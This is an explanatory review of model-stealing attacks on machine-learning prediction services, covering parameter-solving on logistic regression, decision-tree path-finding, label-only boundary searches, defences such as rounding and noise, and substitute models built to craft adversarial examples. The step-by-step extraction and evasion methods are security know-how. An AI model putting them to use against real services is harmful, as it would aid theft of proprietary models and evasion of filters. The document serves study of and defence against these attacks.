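# Model stealing attacks on classifiers and generative models, from 2016 to 2026

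## What model stealing is, and the ideas it came from

In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker copies a private machine-learning model just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The private model is called the victim model and the copy the substitute model, though papers also call the copy a surrogate, clone, student or knockoff. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, carried out the first such attacks on commercial prediction services, targeting Amazon and BigML. Most later work uses the setting they described, in which a company trains a model on confidential data and lets customers use it through an API, a programming interface that takes an input and returns a prediction. The model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, stay on the company's servers. Customers often pay per query; in 2016 Google's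 minimum price was 50 cents per thousand queries. An attacker therefore has a query budget, a limit on the number of queries that depends on the attacker's money and how closely the provider watches for attacks.

The usual attack has two steps. The attacker gathers inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ (the surrogate dataset), sends them to the victim $V$, and pairs each input with the answer $V(x_i)$ to form a transfer set. The attacker then trains a substitute $S$ to make

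$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(S(x_i), V(x_i)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ measures how far apart two answers lie. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, define extraction in roughly these terms, with $N$ capped by the query budget. Some attacks skip the training and solve for the parameters directly.

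How much the attacker learns from a query depends on what comes back. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of access to a classifier. For one photograph and a model with three classes they might look like this:

| What the victim returns | Example |
|---|---|
| Top label | cat |
| Top label and its confidence value | cat 0.90 |
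| The highest few confidence values | cat 0.90, dog 0.09 |
| All confidence values | cat 0.90, dog 0.09, fox 0.01 |
| Logits | cat 5.0, dog 2.7, fox 0.5 |

Researchers call the top row label-only or hard-label access. Confidence values are the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes, and logits are the raw scores it uses to compute them. Outside classification, the answer may be a text, an image, or an embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder model computes from an input for other models to use. Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. Zhao and colleagues separate black-box attackers, who have only the interface, from grey-box attackers, who also know something about the architecture or the training data.

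### Copies of classifiers and copies of generators

A discriminative model labels an input, for example as spam or not spam, or as one of a thousand kinds of object. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a generative model as one that produces new content, such as text or images, with properties similar to those of its training data.

A copy of a classifier maps the same inputs to the same set of labels, so anyone with access to both models can count how often they agree. A copy of a generator is harder to define, because the same model can produce different texts from the same prompt. A faithful copy might reproduce the probabilities of each next word, or it might only do a given job equally well, such as writing equally good code in different programs. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the replication of capabilities as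 the goal. *JudgeStealer* (2026) defines the goal as closely matching input-output behaviour, and treats the recovery of weights or architecture as a different kind of attack. The copy doesn't have to be a general text generator. In one attack that *JudgeStealer* describes, the attacker collects a chatbot's answers on one task and trains a much smaller model for that task alone.

### Accuracy, fidelity and exact copies

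Two numbers describe how good a substitute classifier is. Task accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer $y$; fidelity is how often it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[S(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[S(x) = V(x)].$$

If a victim and a substitute are each 90% accurate on a two-class task, each gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. If their errors never coincide, they disagree on 200 inputs and fidelity is 80%. If they fail on the same 100 inputs, they agree on every input, because there is only one wrong label to give. In general, with error rates $e_V$ and $e_S$ and a share $b$ of inputs that both get wrong, two-class fidelity is $1 - e_V - e_S + 2b$. If the errors were independent, $b$ would be 1% and fidelity would be 82%, even with no copying. An agreement figure therefore means little without the models' accuracies, and Jagielski and colleagues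 give this caution about their own result of about 93% agreement between models on a task where accuracy was 90%.

Researchers reported both measures long before anyone worried about theft. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried neural networks to build decision trees that people could read. On voting records from the US Congress, the network was right 92.2% of the time and the tree 90.8%, and they agreed on 95.9% of cases. By the formula, the tree repeated more than four-fifths of the network's errors. In recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7% of cases, so the tree repeated about two-fifths of the network's errors. Either tree could replace its network, but only the voting tree would help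 much in predicting its network's errors.

The strictest form of fidelity is what Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, where $S(x) = V(x)$ for every possible input. Even then the weights may differ. If a hidden unit contributes $v \cdot \max(0, wx + b)$ to a network's output, doubling $w$ and $b$ while halving $v$ leaves that contribution the same. Reordering the units also leaves the output unchanged, so no query can reveal which version the owner has. Jagielski and colleagues reserve "exact extraction" for identical weights, which they show to be impossible for this reason. In its achievable sense, exact extraction means recovering the parameters up to changes that leave the outputs the same. Functional extraction is a weaker goal than either. It copies the victim's behavior, usually by training on its answers, without trying to recover the weights. Despite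 the similar name, it does not guarantee functional equivalence.

### Why anyone would do it

Which measure matters depends on the attacker's motive. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) divides attackers into thieves and scouts. A thief wants to stop paying for the API or to profit from the copy, and has no use for the victim's mistakes, so task accuracy matters most. Providers who recover training costs through query fees lose money whenever extraction is cheaper than continued use. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) needed only about nine cents' worth of Amazon queries to extract most of the simple linear classifiers they tried.

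Some attackers copy a model so that they can attack the original. For example, someone with a copy of a spam filter can test as many messages as they like on the copy, and send the real filter only the ones that get through. This fails if the two models make mistakes on different inputs, so the attacker needs a copy with high fidelity, meaning one that closely matches the original's outputs, especially on the altered inputs that the attack will use.

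The remaining motive Tramèr and colleagues give is to obtain private data. Many methods for inferring facts about a model's training data work better when the attacker has the model's parameters. Some types of model also contain training examples outright, so anyone who extracts the model gets those examples too.

The literature treats these data attacks separately from model stealing. NIST describes data reconstruction, which recovers all or part of training records; membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in the training set; and property inference, which estimates facts about the whole set, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Revealing membership alone can cause harm, for instance when the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a model's outputs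 reveal about any one record, protects against reconstruction and membership inference. NIST notes that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

Model stealing also differs from breaking into a server and copying the weight file. The intruder gets the true parameters directly, while a model stealer has to learn about the model through the same interface that customers use. Side-channel attacks fall between the two. Some recover a network from the electromagnetic emissions of the chip running it, and NIST counts these as extraction.

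### Learning by asking questions

The theory of learning a function by choosing which questions to ask is older than prediction APIs. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied a learner who must identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle, an idealised source of correct answers. In a membership query, the learner names one element and the oracle says whether it is in the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description of the whole set, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample. In one example, the unknown set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. Asking whether a particular pair of twos beats a particular pair of jacks is a membership query. Proposing that the first hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of equal value is an equivalence query, and the oracle could return the same twos and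 jacks as a counterexample.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a classifier with label-only access answers membership queries. With two classes, each answer carries one bit. An API does not answer equivalence queries, but Angluin showed that random sampling can replace them. The learner tests its proposed description on random examples and accepts it as probably close to right if no example in a large enough sample contradicts it. An attacker who compares a substitute with the victim on fresh inputs is using the same test, and the guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample.

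A learner who chooses which points to have labelled can need far fewer of them than one who receives random points. In the simplest example Chandrasekaran and colleagues give, points on a line have the label −1 up to some threshold and +1 beyond it. A learner who receives random labelled points needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. A learner who chooses the points can halve the interval containing the threshold each time, and so needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of one in a thousand, that means about ten points instead of roughly a thousand.

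Some hidden sets take exponentially many queries to identify, however the learner chooses them. If the set contains a single string of $n$ zeros and ones, each "no" rules out only one string, and Angluin's learner may need $2^n - 1$ queries. Jagielski and colleagues built a similarly hard neural network, $3k$ units wide, that returns zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Finding that fraction can take on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values an input feature can have. With 8-bit pixels and $k = 4$, the network is twelve units wide and can take about four billion queries. This worst-case result rules out a method that needs few queries on every network, but it leaves open how hard ordinary trained networks are to steal.

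Angluin also saw a practical obstacle. To get an expert's verdict on an X-ray with certain features, a learning program must first generate a convincing X-ray. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that invented inputs are awkward for human labellers but much less so for automated ones. A prediction API will return a label for random noise just as it does for a photograph, and several later attacks rely on this behaviour.

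### Learning from another model's answers

Training one model on another's outputs began in engineering, as a way to reduce the computation needed to run large models. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil passed unlabelled data through a large ensemble (a group of models that predict jointly), recorded the scores, and trained a single small network to reproduce them. They called this model compression. Ba and Caruana recall in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks had a thousandth as many parameters and were often just as accurate. They add that a perfect mimic would make the same mistakes as the original.

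Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the method and named it distillation. Their account of why it works also explains why confidence values are worth having. A classifier that recognises a BMW gives very little probability to "garbage truck", but many times more than it gives to "carrot", and such ratios carry information about how the model generalises. Because the numbers are so small, ordinary training hardly registers them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

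$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T = 4$, the cat, dog and fox probabilities in the table above change from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs, it made 74.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student network made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for that class, a constant added to the class's score, was far too low. With the bias corrected, it recognised 98.6% of the threes without having trained on any. They tuned the correction on the test set, which an attacker without labelled threes could not do. Even so, the large network's answers on other digits passed on much of what it had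 learned about threes, which suggests that a surrogate dataset need not cover everything in the victim's training data.

### When the owner does not cooperate

Distillation and functional extraction can use the same training code, but an owner distilling a model has its training data, its logits, and as many answers as the hardware can produce. An attacker has to work without these advantages.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides attacks by the data the attacker starts with. Data-based attacks use knowledge of the training data or a surrogate dataset. Data-free attacks synthesise their queries and use the victim's outputs to improve the next batch.

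An attacker who receives probabilities instead of logits loses some information but can still adjust the temperature. Ba and Caruana give the example of logits (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10), which produce identical probabilities. To apply a temperature $T$, the attacker raises each returned probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives exactly what the victim model would have produced at that temperature. Jagielski and colleagues trained their substitutes this way with $T = 1.5$. The method requires precise probabilities. If the API rounds to two decimals, probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion both become zero, and changing the temperature cannot recover the difference. With label-only access, the attacker has to infer how the victim scores the classes from the places where its label changes.

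Queries cost money, and the model's owner can also defend against them. Zhao and colleagues list rate limits, monitoring for abnormal query patterns, rounding the answers, and adding noise to them. Because rounding and noise also affect the answers customers receive, they treat defence as a constrained optimisation problem in which the owner maximises the substitute model's error while keeping the change to legitimate answers below a fixed tolerance.

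## 2016: solving for the parameters behind prediction APIs

In 2016, customers of a machine-learning service could upload a dataset, have the company train a model on it, and then send the model inputs over the internet. Tramèr and colleagues compared five such services, run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, BigML and PredictionIO. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not let customers download the trained model. Google and BigML let a model's owner charge other users for predictions, which only makes sense if those users cannot obtain the model itself.

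All the services except PredictionIO returned confidence values along with the label. BigML gave them to five decimal places and Amazon to sixteen significant digits. A sixteen-digit probability gives an attacker much more information than a one-bit label. It is nearly the exact output of a formula whose only unknowns are the model's parameters, so an attacker who collects enough of these values can solve for the parameters.

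### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers that return a probability, and all five services offered it. The model multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds a bias $\beta$, and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

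The sigmoid has an inverse. If $p = \sigma(t)$, then $t = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so every answer from the API gives the attacker an equation:

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The attacker chose $x$ and received $p$, so the equation is linear in its only unknowns, the $d$ weights and the bias. Finding these $d+1$ unknowns takes $d+1$ equations, and the solution is unique if the equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others. Random inputs almost always meet this condition.

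Take a victim with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias $0.5$. Queried at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it returns about 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. The inverse sigmoid turns these into 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, so

$$\beta = 0.5, \qquad w_1 + \beta = 2.5, \qquad w_2 + \beta = -0.5,$$

and subtraction gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. With label-only access, the same three queries would have returned positive, positive and negative, which fits infinitely many other models.

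Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions for six two-class datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Every substitute gave the same label as the victim on every input tested, and its probabilities differed from the victim's by less than one part in a billion. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them as a single batch.

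The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data. A customer could therefore have a company train a model on a very large dataset, extract it with $d+1$ predictions, and then use the copy without paying for more predictions.

### More classes and a hidden layer

A softmax model extends logistic regression to $c$ classes. It has a weight vector and a bias for each class, $c(d+1)$ parameters in all, and computes

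$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot x + \beta_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + \beta_j}}.$$

Each query now gives $c$ equations, one per probability. Tramèr and colleagues solved them with the same kind of numerical optimisation used to train such a model, but fitted the victim's probabilities instead of labels. With a small penalty on large weights, this problem has only one minimum, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a wrong answer. Their main example was a model trained to predict race on Adult, a public dataset of about 49,000 people. The model had 530 parameters, and 530 queries produced a substitute that agreed with it on every tested input. The computation took about three seconds on a laptop.

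For softmax, even this is more than the mathematics requires. The logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities is linear again:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j) \cdot x + (\beta_i - \beta_j).$$

So $d+1$ queries, or 106 for this model, determine all the differences between the classes' parameters, and the outputs depend on nothing else.

That shortcut fails for neural networks. A network with one hidden layer first feeds the input to $h$ units, each with its own weights and a non-linear function, and then applies a softmax model to the units' outputs. Taking logarithms still removes the softmax, but what remains is a product of unknown output weights with non-linear functions of unknown hidden weights. On the Adult data, with 105 features, 20 hidden units and 5 classes, there are $105 \cdot 20 + 20 + 20 \cdot 5 + 5 = 2{,}225$ unknowns. The fitting problem also has local minima, where the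 optimiser can settle on a network that does not match the victim. Extra queries helped:

| Queries | Queries per unknown | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Fidelity here means agreement between the copied model and the original. With few queries, high fidelity is harder to achieve on random inputs, because they include many combinations of features that no real person has.

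In all these experiments the attacker knew what type of model to solve for. When the type is uncertain, Tramèr and colleagues suggest "extract-and-test", which means attacking under each plausible assumption in turn and keeping the substitute that best predicts some held-out answers. Every attempt can use the same set of answers, so a wrong guess takes more computation but no extra queries. Using a large, flexible substitute instead works less well. When they extracted the 530-parameter softmax model as if it were a network with 1,000 hidden units, they used ten times as many queries and still got only 99.5% agreement, with probabilities off by about 0.01.

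### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether a size is above 40, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a label and a confidence value. Most small changes to the input don't change the output, so there is no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the label and confidence value together to identify the leaf, which usually works because two leaves seldom share both a label and a confidence value to five decimal places. An attacker who can tell which leaf an input reached can work out the tests that led there.

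The paper illustrates its path-finding attack with a tree that has two features, a size from 0 to 100 and a colour. The attacker sends size 50 and colour red, and notes the name of the leaf. The attacker then tries sizes 0 and 100 with the same colour and gets two other names, so the tree must test size. Binary search finds that the name changes at 40 and at 60, and trying the other colours shows that only red leads to the original leaf. This leaf therefore holds red inputs with sizes above 40 and up to 60. Every new name belongs to another leaf, and the attacker repeats the procedure from each one until no unexplored leaves remain. Finding one threshold to a precision of 0.001 on this scale takes about 17 queries.

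In theory, leaf names can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to steal a decision tree. When every feature is a yes-or-no question, path-finding takes a number of queries proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. Kushilevitz and Mansour's method, the best known at the time for labels alone, can take exponentially more queries when the tree is deep and lopsided.

BigML also accepted queries with missing features, which reduced the number of queries the attack needed. If a query lacked the feature that a node tested, the service stopped at that node and returned its prediction and confidence. An attacker can therefore start with an empty query, which stops at the top node, and fill in one feature at a time. The answer changes only when the attacker fills in the feature that the top node tests. The attacker then repeats the process for each lower layer of the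 tree.

Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on eight trees that BigML's users had published. Four of them show the range of results, with agreement on test data in brackets:

| What the tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct leaf names | Queries, all features given | Queries, some features missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 (100%) | 29,609 (100%) |
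| How a person likes steak cooked | 193 | 28 | 3,652 (92.45%) | 4,013 (100%) |
| Whether an email is spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 (87.20%) | 21,808 (99.70%) |
| Credit risk of a borrower | 26 | 25 | 1,722 (100%) | 1,150 (100%) |

When neighbouring leaves have the same identifier, a binary search between them detects no change and misses the test that separates them. This happened often on the steak tree, where the basic attack stopped after reaching only some of the leaves. Starting from the root of the tree avoided most of this problem.

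### The tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on live services, using victim models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon they extracted a softmax model of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a logistic regression that predicts income from the Adult data with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, the two attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. On BigML they extracted the credit-risk tree with 1,150 queries in about 10 minutes, and the steak tree with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. All four substitutes matched their victims on every tested input. They told the affected companies about the results in February 2016.

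The income model took more queries because Amazon transformed the inputs before classifying them. By default, it sorted each numeric feature into bins, each holding an equal share of the training examples, and gave every bin its own weight. The attackers first had to find the bin edges by sweeping a feature through its range and noting where the output jumped. These edges also show how the training data's values are distributed. Amazon treated an omitted feature as zero, so a query with one feature filled in isolated the weight of a single bin. Where the documentation did not describe the processing, the attackers guessed it and tested the guess by attempting an extraction.

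In *Hype or Reality?*, a post on BigML's blog, atakancetinsoy (2016) replied that the research posed no threat to the company's platform because owners could already download their own models and no customer was charging others for predictions. atakancetinsoy also called many of the results obvious, because any model that answers queries can label a training set for a copy. That is true of approximate copies, which researchers had been making from neural networks since the 1990s, but it does not apply to a copy that needs 41 queries and reproduces the victim's probabilities to nine decimal places.

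Google shut down its Prediction API in April 2018, and Amazon has closed its service to new users, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*. The USENIX Security conference gave the paper a Test of Time Award in August 2026. In the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* (2026), Ristenpart, one of the paper's five authors, describes hardening prediction interfaces as still an open challenge.

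### Training data inside the parameters

When a model contains training examples, the equations have those examples among their unknowns. Kernel logistic regression scores an input by its similarity to a stored selection of training points $x_1, \dots, x_s$:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{s} \alpha_{i,r}\, K(x, x_r) + \beta_i,$$

where $K$ measures similarity, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model on small images of handwritten digits, with 20 of the images stored inside. They solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, starting from random noise, and recovered images that clearly resembled the stored ones.

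That attack assumed the attacker knew how many images the model stored. A second attack dropped this assumption by treating a model that stored all 1,257 training images as if it stored only ten. The recovered images looked like the average digit of each class, so they revealed less about any one training image. No provider offered kernel logistic regression at the time, so this work demonstrated the risk without attacking a product.

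An extracted model can also reduce the number of API queries needed for model inversion. This attack, which Fredrikson and colleagues had introduced, searches for the input that a classifier scores highest for a chosen class. On a face recogniser, it can produce a recognisable picture of a person in the training set. Reconstructing one face through an API took about 20,600 queries, so reconstructing all 40 people in the dataset would have taken around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract the recogniser, a softmax model with 412,160 parameters, and then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own machine. The pictures looked the same as those made with the true model.

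Extraction reduces the number of queries about 20-fold but saves much less time. Solving for the parameters took 10 hours, compared with an estimated 16 hours for the direct attack. The reduction in queries also depends on the attacker wanting many faces, since direct inversion for a single person needs half as many queries as extraction.

### Returning only the label

All of these attacks rely on confidence values, so the obvious countermeasure is to return only labels. Spammers attacking filters had always worked under that restriction, because they see only whether a message got through. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) had shown that labels are enough to recover a linear classifier, which decides by whether $w \cdot x + \beta$ is positive or negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where this sum is zero, and an attacker can locate it by finding where the label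 changes.

Their method starts from one input of each class. The attacker changes the features of one input to match the other, one at a time, until the label flips. The feature that flipped it must have a non-zero weight, and a binary search along that feature finds a point almost exactly on the boundary. The attacker then steps one unit away from the boundary along the same feature and measures how far each of the other features has to move before the label flips again, which is a shorter distance for features with larger weights.

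For the victim used above, with $w = (2,-1)$ and bias 0.5, the input $(0,0)$ is positive and $(-1,0)$ is negative. Binary search between them finds the boundary at $x_1 = -0.25$. The attacker then lowers $x_1$ by one unit, to $(-1.25, 0)$, and finds that the label flips when $x_2$ falls to −2. The second feature therefore has half the weight of the first, with the opposite sign. If the attacker sets the first weight to 1, the copy has $w = (1, -0.5)$ and bias 0.25, which are half the true values. The attacker cannot recover the missing factor of two from labels, because doubling every parameter does not move the boundary. The copy gives the right label everywhere but the wrong probabilities, such as 0.562 instead of 0.622 at $(0,0)$.

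Lowd and Meek wanted to disguise a given message with the fewest word changes that would get it past a filter, rather than to copy the filter's model. Real filters mostly check whether a word is present or absent, which leaves no intermediate values for a binary search to test. They proved that with such features, even deciding whether a feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. A spammer who doesn't need the best possible disguise can start from a legitimate message and change it step by step into the spam for as long as the filter lets it through. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, this method took a median of 25,000 queries for one type of filter and 10,000 for another, using only the 1,000 most common English words. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the best possible one. These figures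 exclude runs in which the attacker found no word that changed the filter's decision, which were 16% of the runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

When Tramèr and colleagues applied the boundary search to their logistic regressions, it took 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations, because each weight requires a whole binary search instead of one answer. They extended the search to support vector machines with polynomial kernels, which have curved boundaries, by working in a transformed space where the boundary is flat. For the more common radial-basis kernel, that space has infinitely many dimensions, so the method doesn't work. The search also doesn't work with more than two classes.

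For those cases they trained a substitute on the labels. In the version that worked best, adaptive retraining, the attacker trains on a first batch of random queries, sends the victim the points about which the substitute is least certain, retrains, and repeats. The average numbers of queries, with agreement in brackets, show what withholding confidence values achieves:

| Victim | With confidence values | Labels only |
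|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Softmax model | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |
| Support vector machine, radial-basis kernel | returns none | 2,050 (over 99%) |

The cost rises by up to a factor of 100, which is a real obstacle to getting free predictions but a minor one to evading a fraud detector. At Google's minimum price, 26,000 queries cost 13 dollars. On the neural networks, choosing queries near the decision boundary worked little better than choosing them at random.

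Later work reduced some of these query counts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues adopted an active-learning algorithm that finds a linear classifier to within an error $\varepsilon$ from about $2d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. For radial-basis support vector machines, they generated many random points, queried only the one closest to the substitute's current boundary, and retrained the substitute after every answer. This took 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the 2016 method. They also extracted decision trees without any leaf names, with efficiency they describe as comparable. *TrEEStealer* (2026), however, describes their tree attack as needing more queries than path-finding for a slight gain in accuracy.

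### Rounding and other countermeasures

A provider whose customers need confidence values can round them. In the worked example, rounding to two decimals gives 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, from which the attacker computes weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. This model is slightly wrong but still gives the right label for almost every input. Rounding distorts the attacker's estimates more when a probability is close to 0 or 1, because a probability that rounds to 1.00 has no finite inverse, so the attacker has to pick inputs nearer the boundary.

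Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern on their softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, and BigML was already rounding to five. Rounding to three or two made the substitutes worse, but they remained far better than those trained on labels alone. Attacks on decision trees were more sensitive to rounding, because it gives more leaves the same identifier. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most classification trees, though for two of them it took rounding to two decimals. Trees that predict a number, such as a medical bill, were unaffected, since the predicted number already identifies the leaf.

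Adding errors to the answers offers limited protection. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that if the server flips labels at random with a small fixed probability, the price of extracting a linear classifier from Amazon rises from 9 cents to $3.65. A defence that varies the errors according to the input stopped attacks that choose their queries strategically, but it failed against ordinary training on random points.

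Tramèr and colleagues showed that differential privacy can protect the training data without protecting the model. For example, a learning algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, but anyone can recover the weights by solving the equations. They suggested applying the guarantee to the parameters instead, so that no query could distinguish between two similar models, but left open how to do this.

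They also suspected that ensembles such as random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, would be harder to copy. BigML made the same point in its blog post, and added that it could easily detect and throttle a systematic search of the input space. Throttling could plausibly work against path-finding, which sends thousands of queries that differ in one feature, but it would do little against 41 random queries.

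Forests are vulnerable when the service explains its decisions. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change that would have altered a prediction, such as how much more income a rejected borrower would have needed. The attacker submits the centre of a region of inputs and asks for the nearest point in the region with a different label. Because trees and forests test one feature at a time, each feature on which the two points differ reveals the exact position of a threshold. The attacker splits the region at these thresholds and repeats the process on each piece until every piece has only one label. The copy then matches the original model on every possible input. For single trees, the attack took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding.

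This requires an unusual service, one that always returns the true nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies. Khouna and colleagues also tested forests on only one dataset, which had five features. In the worst case, the number of queries multiplies with each additional feature the model uses.

### Why deep networks were out of reach

The largest neural network in these experiments had 20 hidden units, and the number of queries grew with the number of parameters. At five queries per parameter, extracting a network with 25 million parameters would take 125 million queries, which would cost $62,500 at Google's 2016 price. If the API returned only labels, extraction at 100 queries per parameter would cost $1.25 million.

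Deeper networks are harder to extract mainly because of their structure, not because of the money required. Each additional layer puts more unknowns inside non-linear functions of other unknowns, which creates more local minima where the fit can end up. The attacker also has to guess the number of layers and their widths. Boundary searches are less effective too, because a point on a deep network's boundary reveals little about where the boundary runs elsewhere, whereas a few points are enough to determine a flat boundary.

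*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions whether attackers can extract complex models with few queries. It argues that reported successes, including the 2016 result on small networks, come mostly from the attacker's access to suitable data. This explanation does not fit the equation-solving attacks, which used random inputs and drew their information from the confidence values. It fits image classifiers better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best methods for choosing which images to label improve results by at most 7% when the learner can have 5% of the images labelled. Clever querying alone would therefore not extract deep networks the way it had extracted linear models. Researchers first trained copies that behave like the victim, regardless of their weights, and from 2019 found ways to recover the weights by using the particular structure of these networks.

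## 2017 to 2020: training copies of deep image classifiers

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried Tramèr and colleagues' approach on deep image classifiers and got copies that did no better than guessing. The attacks that succeeded used functional extraction instead. Training the substitute is routine, so these attacks differ mainly in which images they send the victim. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Picking those numbers at random almost always produces static, and a classifier's outputs on static reveal little about how it classifies real pictures.

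### Copying a model in order to fool it

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) copied classifiers in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* to make adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that people hardly notice but that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. In their illustration, a classifier mistakes a slightly altered stop sign for a yield sign. To find such a change, an attacker needs to know how the model's output responds to each pixel, which an API does not reveal. The attacker can compute this on a copy, and an image that fools the copy often fools the original too.

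The attack needs only labels and a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit for a model that reads handwriting. The attacker has the victim label the seeds and trains a first substitute $F$ on them. For each image $x$ that the victim has labelled $c$, the attacker then computes how the substitute's score for $c$ changes with each pixel. These derivatives form one row of the substitute's Jacobian, the table of all its outputs' derivatives. The attacker uses their signs to make a new image:

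$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and pixels running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this makes each pixel brighter or darker by a tenth of the full range. The victim labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set, and the process repeats. The method aims to concentrate queries in directions where the output is changing, because those take more examples to learn. When Papernot and colleagues queried with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

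The set doubles every round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can let the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds and then create new images from only $\kappa$ randomly chosen ones per round. For $n$ seeds and $\rho$ rounds, this reduces the number of queries from $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ to $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. With $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, the attacker needs 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

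Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier from 50,000 images they uploaded. It was 94.97% accurate, and they could not see its architecture or parameters. They started one substitute from 150 images in the standard test set and another from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad:

| | 150 test-set images | 100 hand-drawn digits |
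|---|---|---|
| Substitute's accuracy on the seeds alone | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| After three rounds of new images | 74.86% | 36.87% |
| After six rounds | 81.20% | 67.00% |
| Adversarial examples that also fooled MetaMind | 84.24% | 78.72% |

The adversarial examples changed each pixel by up to 0.3, which left the digits readable to people. Both copies were poor at classifying digits, but their adversarial examples still fooled the original model, and those from the much less accurate copy worked almost as well. On a traffic-sign classifier, adversarial examples from a copy with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from copies with 71% accuracy. The attack also worked on models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples that Papernot and colleagues made with simple logistic-regression copies.

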